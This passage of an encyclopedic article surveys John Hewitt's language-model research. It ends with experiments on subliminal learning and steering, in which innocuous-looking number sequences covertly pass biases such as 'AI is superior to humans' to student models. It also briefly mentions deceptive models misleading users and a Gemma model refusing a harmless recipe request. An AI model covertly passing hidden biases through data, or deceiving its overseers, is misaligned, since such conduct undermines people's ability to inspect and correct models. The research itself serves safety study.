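Their own remedy was to allow negative weights, so that the context can subtract a sense. In a financial sentence, for example, the river sense of *bank* gets a weight of −0.50. This narrowed the gap at 350M from 2.46 points to 1.94. But it also weakens the original guarantee, because an edit that makes *she* less likely in one sentence could now make the word more likely in another.

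Skianis and colleagues also repeated the gender experiment on ordinary Backpacks, using a different measure of bias. Removing each profession's most gendered sense cut bias by 30.8% at 170M parameters and 25.3% at 350M. The method still works in a model twice the size of Hewitt's, although they trained only one model at each size for this test.

In *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026) built larger Backpacks around Transformers of up to 762M parameters and adapted them from English to Indonesian and Swahili. The largest model's average accuracy on three benchmarks was about 2.2 points higher than the smallest's. But this test compared Backpacks only with one another, and the researchers deliberately kept the models under a billion parameters. It is still unknown whether Backpacks can compete at the size of current models.

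Converting an existing model would avoid training a large Backpack from scratch, but so far it has failed. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, tried it on a 360M model, and perplexity rose from 25.1 to between 196 and 357. They then left the original model intact and added sense vectors alongside it, which kept perplexity at 25.09. However, predictions in this design no longer depend on the sense vectors alone, so removing an association from those vectors may leave it elsewhere in the model.

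### Editing models and following instructions

Hewitt had chosen the sense vectors for his first edits by hand. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) automated the choice. The researchers gave a model one simple example of each desired behaviour, such as *The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis*, and tested it on more complicated text. For each example, their method picks about ten of the Backpack's roughly 800,000 sense vectors, favouring those with more weight in the example than in ordinary text, and trains only those. The success rate over six tasks rose by 4.8 percentage points under the strictest limit, which let the model's average error on general text rise by no more than 0.001%, compared with 0.3 points when the whole model was retrained.

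Most of the improvement was in gender bias (12.0 points) and difficult verb forms (10.6), while knowledge of capitals improved by only 2.6. The team also transferred the edits to GPT-J, an ordinary model 35 times larger, by adding the change in the Backpack's scores to GPT-J's scores. This gained 4.1 points under the strictest limit, compared with 1.0 for the best direct editing method, but direct editing did better under the two looser limits. An earlier version of the paper received an honourable mention for best paper at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop. Cruz and Aji later tested edits to the sense vectors they had added to an ordinary model. Strengthening one sense vector made suitable substitutes for a word more likely in 89.8% of 5,161 cases, though the average increase was only about 0.1%.

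Hewitt's other main project of 2024 was about instruction tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Developers usually train the model on instructions paired with good responses. Without this training, it may continue *Give me a recipe for tiramisu* with a request for another recipe. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the instructions from 1,030 such pairs and trained Llama-2-7B on the responses alone. In automated comparisons, this model beat a normally tuned one 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality, while the untuned model won 2.4% of the time. Llama-2-7B seems to learn which responses fit which instructions before any tuning. The untuned model gave the right response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction in 80.4% of cases, slightly more often than the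 tuned model did.

Even training on a single task helped. A model trained only to write poems won 22.9% of comparisons, and one trained only on maths problems won 23.7%. One trained on chess games won 2.1% because it answered almost everything with chess moves. With three handwritten rules and no further training, the model won 24.4%. The rules made it gradually more likely to stop, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. Llama 2's original training data might have included instructions, so the team repeated the main experiment on OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally included any, and got 43.7%. A model trained for one narrow job may still follow other kinds of instructions, so its developers should test its safety as they would a general chatbot's.

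### Long outputs and long inputs

Hewitt also worked on two papers about length, both led by other researchers. Language models usually learn to produce a special symbol at the end of a text. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) tested whether learning this symbol makes models worse at writing texts longer than their training examples. They trained models with and without it, then made both write to the correct length. On closing brackets in sequences ten times longer than those in training, models without the symbol scored 0.86 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for models with it. On the standard version of a test of commands for a simulated robot, accuracy was 61% without the symbol and 18% with it.

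Models trained with the symbol seemed to track their position in the text in a way that failed at new lengths. But leaving the symbol out did not consistently improve German translation, and a model without it has no way to determine when to stop. Benjamin Newman, a student whom Hewitt mentored, led the work, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2020 BlackboxNLP workshop. Hewitt also won a fourth-place prize in the Two Sigma Fellowship that year.

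*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied how language models handle long inputs. Nelson Liu led the project, and Hewitt was third author. The researchers gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was usually highest when that passage came first or last. With 20 or 30 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall below the 56.1% it achieved with no passages at all. However, Claude-1.3 was almost perfect at a simpler task, looking up random codes in a long list, so the weakness was not universal.

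A year later, *HELMET* (2024) reported that models still had trouble recalling facts from the middle and earlier parts of inputs of up to 128,000 tokens (words or word pieces). *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reported that training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about short segments of long texts largely solved the problem. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results are a poor guide to how well current models use long inputs.

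### Teaching and mentoring

Hewitt began teaching as an undergraduate. According to his CV, he taught a weekly class of 14 students for Penn's course on data structures and algorithms. He wrote homework and a lecture for Penn's computational linguistics course and advised teams on their final projects. He also volunteered at Old Rochester Regional High School, where he taught a short series called *The Math that Runs the World*.

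He taught on CS224N, Stanford's course on language processing with deep learning. As a teaching assistant in 2020, he gave two lectures and ran the programme for students who designed their own final projects. In 2021 and 2023 he was head teaching assistant and co-instructor. He helped design the curriculum, wrote and taught lectures, and managed a team of 22 to 29 assistants. He received an award for being in the top 5% of teaching assistants in the computer science department. In July 2023 he co-taught a tutorial at ACL on generating text from language models.

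He founded weekly office hours at Stanford for undergraduates who wanted advice on research, and several students he mentored became published authors. Newman led a second paper with him in 2021 on better ways to test models' grammar. Ethan Chi led a 2020 paper that looked in multilingual BERT for grammatical relations shared across languages. Ruth-Ann Armstrong led the creation of a Jamaican Patois dataset for testing whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. Sarah Chen, Lora Xie and Edward Adams, all undergraduates, co-authored the paper on model editing.

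Hewitt has also made the materials for his version of Columbia's natural language processing course public through his homepage.

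## Research at Columbia and Google DeepMind

Hewitt's research group at Columbia pursues his aims of safety, control and efficacy "by deeply understanding the underlying neural networks", according to its web page, *John's As-Yet Unnamed Lab*. Its one doctoral student, Tianyi Lorena Yan, joined in 2025. The page also lists three master's students (George Morgulis, Dean Casey and Melody Ma, whose listed dates end in 2026), three undergraduates (Ada Glinski, Alexandru-Iulius Jerpelea and Daniel Zhang) and a visitor, Saeyoung Rho. Hewitt plans to admit about four more doctoral students for autumn 2027.

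People can edit a Backpack's sense vectors, but models without that design don't have them. At Google DeepMind, Hewitt began working on a method of teaching new words to ordinary models.

### The argument for new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo astonished experts with its 37th move in a game it won against the champion Lee Sedol, and the general idea behind that move is still unknown. A team that included Kim found chess concepts in the program AlphaZero that were new to people, and taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and his co-authors expect differences even in familiar concepts, such as whether a text is positive or negative.

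Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts will widen as models grow, because a machine with superhuman abilities must know things that people don't. They add that a meaningless change to a prompt can still alter a model's response drastically. On the other hand, models went from barely coherent paragraphs to good poems and code within a few years, so their concepts may be converging on ours. The argument about superhuman abilities works for Go and chess, but it applies less to everyday concepts, where a small difference may not matter.

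If the concepts differ, they argue, understanding a model is a communication problem in which people need to learn the machine's concepts and convey their own. Many researchers would rather reverse-engineer the network, mapping each feature and circuit until they can explain every decision. Hewitt and his co-authors doubt that this can keep up with ever larger models. They also point out that biologists have mapped the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand it in any meaningful way. Even if a map isn't enough, people may still need one, especially if a model communicates dishonestly.

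The argument concludes that communication needs new words. A successful new word, such as *doomscroll*, is specific enough to be informative and general enough to reuse. A new word also discourages people from assuming too much. For example, in 2017 OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A different name would have reminded people that the machine's concept only overlaps with the human concept of sentiment.

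Hewitt and his co-authors accept that existing words may be able to describe anything if the description is long enough, but say that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. Without the word *house*, people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form *houseboat* or *courthouse*. Their claim is therefore weaker than their title, since it means that the existing vocabulary is inconvenient rather than inadequate.

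They also reported early experiments. When asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, Google's Gemma model nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. A new word for "diverse" raised that chance considerably. Another word stood for what Gemma rates as a good response. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds. This was consistent with its ratings, which were often lowest for refusals.

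### How a model learns a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the method more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), which they presented at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. To teach Gemma-3-4B a neologism, or new word, meaning "single-sentence", they added the word to the model's vocabulary and gave it the vector of an unrelated word, *accurate*. They added *Give me a ___ answer* to each of 700 questions, with the new word in the blank. A stronger model wrote three single-sentence answers per question, and the researchers paired each one with a typical Gemma answer.

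Then they froze the whole model except for the new word's vector $E_c$, and trained that vector to solve

$$\min_{E_c}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y^{(c)}, y^{(r)})\right]$$

Here *x* is the question with the added request, $y^{(c)}$ is the single-sentence answer and $y^{(r)}$ is the usual one. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model assigns $y^{(c)}$ a higher probability, both in absolute terms and relative to $y^{(r)}$. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

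They trained words for seven traits and tested each on 100 new questions. The score is the share of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers that the new word closes:

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{usual score}}{\text{training score} - \text{usual score}}$$

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, compared with 1.2 for the training answers. The new word closed 98% of that gap, bringing the average down to about two sentences. In the table, a score above 100% means the trait was stronger than in the training answers.

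| Trait | New word | Gemma's long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of *like* | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

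The exception is long answers, where the new word raised the average length from 778 words to roughly 1,040, well short of the 1,512 in the training answers. A plain English description did hardly better, so Gemma may be poor at writing long answers however the request is worded.

The method also worked on more complex concepts. Given a new word for things to do with islands, Gemma wrote career advice about being cut off from the "promotion mainland". On four of five such concepts, Gemma scored about as well with the new word as with the full description used to produce the training answers.

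### Asking the model what its words mean

The other columns of the table come from self-verbalization, Hewitt and his co-authors' term for asking Gemma what each new word meant. Nobody had trained it to answer such questions. For the long descriptions, Gemma answered 12 questions, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction. The researchers then replaced the new word with that instruction and measured the effect, a test they call plug-in evaluation.

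The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, but Gemma's ability to describe the traits may not account for all of this. Its answers to the questionnaire often displayed the trait as well as describing it, and Gemini could have inferred the trait from the display. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with the word for frequent use of *like*. Plain English also did nearly as well as the new words, which supports the objection that existing words are enough, at least for simple traits.

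The case for new words is stronger when a concept is hard to describe. One word stood for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Combining this word with words for "short" and "containing numbers" gave an overall score of 0.48, compared with 0.39 with examples. But for shortness alone, examples worked better (92% against 74%).

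Single-word synonyms were much less reliable. Some seem to be left over from the word whose vector the researchers started with. For short answers, the vector started as *accurate*, and Gemma produced *exact*, *precise* and *accurate*. For frequent use of *like*, the vector started as *single*, and Gemma produced *solitary*, *lone* and *single*.

In an informal early experiment, Gemma gave an odd synonym, *lack*, for the word that meant "single-sentence". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the same request cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. Asked for a lack answer about tiramisu, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, followed by "Repeat." Asking for "a record answer" had no effect, so an odd word alone isn't enough to shorten answers. Hewitt and his co-authors call *lack* a machine-only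 synonym. Both models come from Google, so it may not work on other companies' models.

Gemma's explanation of its word was therefore useful, though most people would have dismissed it as a mistake. Conversely, *detailed* sounds like a good synonym for the word that meant "long", but asking for detailed answers made Gemma's slightly shorter. How sensible a model's explanation sounds is a poor guide to whether it is right, so it needs testing. Even a successful test shows only that the words cause the behaviour, and the model may still have no insight into its own workings.

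### Agentic interpretability

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt, Neel Nanda, Noah Fiedel and Oyvind Tafjord of Google DeepMind extended the idea of learning from a model through conversation. They proposed that a model should act like a good teacher. Over a long conversation, it would keep track of what the user knows, notice misunderstandings and offer explanations without waiting for the right question. The user would gradually learn to predict what the model does.

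Their main reason is that models may soon know things that no person does. A chess model could work out that a player understands sacrifices but not complex positions, then use suitable puzzles to teach the player a superhuman concept. They also want people outside the field to understand the models they use, and think the work should start while most models still cooperate. The examples are hypothetical, and the paper contains no experiments.

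Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation can miss important behaviour and that a deceptive model could mislead the user, so they consider methods that examine a model's internals better suited to high-stakes safety work. They suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while altering its internals, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to give answers consistent with what the researchers could see. Evaluation is also difficult, because each user takes the conversation in a different direction and the results are hard to reproduce. Conversations don't produce a finished explanation for others to check, though the model could write a summary at the end.

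The most serious difficulty is that models can't accurately explain why they behave as they do. For example, a model that handles long inputs badly may fail to mention it. Kim and colleagues answer that the user and the model can work out the reasons together, as a friend's questions can help someone understand their own habits. The model's statements then become a source of ideas to test, which is how Hewitt had treated *lack*.

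Models also don't always use their own knowledge well. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that telling four reasoning models to "think step-by-step" raised their scores on factual questions by 0.8 percentage points on average, but three of the four got slightly worse at mathematics. Rewarding one model for correct trivia answers raised its score on new trivia questions from 60.1% to 70.0%, although its written reasoning didn't look consistently better.

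In October 2025 Hewitt gave a talk titled *Interplay research is alignment research with a big bet* at the INTERPLAY workshop, which was about linking studies of models' behaviour with studies of their internals. Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend.

### Subliminal steering

Hewitt's work with Morgulis concerns information that people cannot see in a model's output. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a phenomenon they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on those numbers, and it came to prefer owls too. Numbers can carry a preference because a sequence often has several continuations that are about equally probable, so a slight bias in the teacher can determine which one it writes, and these choices add up over thousands of sequences.

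In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) biased the teacher model with a steering vector instead of an instruction. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, the values it computes as it runs, to push its behaviour in one direction. The bias is easier to trace this way because the researchers know exactly what they added. They presented the work at COLM 2026, a conference on language models.

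They tested nine animal preferences and eight complex biases on versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and Phi with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The complex biases were whole statements, such as "AI is superior to humans" and "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". With instructions, animal preferences passed to the student in only one of the four models, and the statements did not transfer. With steering, both kinds of bias transferred in all four, but the students still assigned the statements low probabilities and rarely produced them outright.

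The student's activations also shifted in the direction of the teacher's steering vector. The shift was largest around the layers where the researchers had steered the teacher, and this peak moved when they steered different layers. When they subtracted the vector from the teacher's activations instead of adding it, the student's activations generally shifted the opposite way.

Morgulis and Hewitt then tried to recover the steering vector from the numbers alone. They froze a model and trained a single new vector to help it predict the sequences. The new vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, whereas one trained on ordinary number sequences showed almost no similarity to it. Adding the recovered vector to a model often made it state the bias in reply to neutral questions such as "Who are you?", and another model could usually identify the bias from those replies. The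 number sequences therefore contained far more information about the bias than the students' behaviour suggested. Morgulis and Hewitt think students' existing tendencies and safety training suppress the bias.

This method cannot yet screen training data because it relies on knowing how the teacher acquired its bias. In early tests, it failed when the teacher had received an instruction. Recovery was also weaker for whole statements than for animals. The same bias sometimes transferred strongly in one run and hardly at all in the next. Morgulis and Hewitt still regard subliminal learning as a safety concern because data that looks harmless can carry a specific bias. They suspect that models with less safety training are more susceptible.

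### When subliminal learning occurs

Two other teams had concluded that subliminal learning needs special conditions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the original weights, which stay fixed. The effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The size that produced the strongest effect also differed between animals.

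The effect also depended on context. One student model, trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction, named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when that instruction was present, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left it out. Nief and colleagues therefore call the effect fragile.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, likewise found subliminal learning only with LoRA-style training. They also reported that it needs an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the size of the changes to each weight separately. With plain gradient descent, which doesn't do this, a few very large updates overwhelmed the signal.

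Morgulis and Hewitt found transfer without either condition, so neither is necessary in principle. Steered biases passed to students when the researchers trained all of the students' weights. The biases also passed under plain gradient descent, though finding suitable settings took a long search. Morgulis and Hewitt note that Nief and colleagues had also seen transfer under plain gradient descent. Their own results don't show that a bias from an ordinary instruction would survive full training, which is the case Nief and colleagues had tested.

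How much the disagreement matters depends on whether instructions and steering vectors work the same way. Morgulis and Hewitt describe steering as a stronger version of subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues' findings support this. In their experiments, an instruction to love an animal acted much like a steering vector inside the teacher, and the student learned a similar vector. Removing that vector from the teacher almost eliminated the transfer. How well a steering vector produced each of 16 animal preferences also predicted which ones would transfer.

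However, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students of steered teachers imitate steering vectors, while students of instructed teachers do not. The failure to recover vectors from instructed teachers' data fits this finding. If the finding is right, Morgulis and Hewitt's results may apply mainly to biases introduced by steering.

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), a follow-up that uses their method, examines why demonstrations of subliminal learning usually take tens of thousands of examples. It treats the student's task as recovering a signal from noisy measurements, where an error barely visible in any one training step can dominate the final result. Correcting for this error mathematically brought the student's vector substantially closer to the teacher's.
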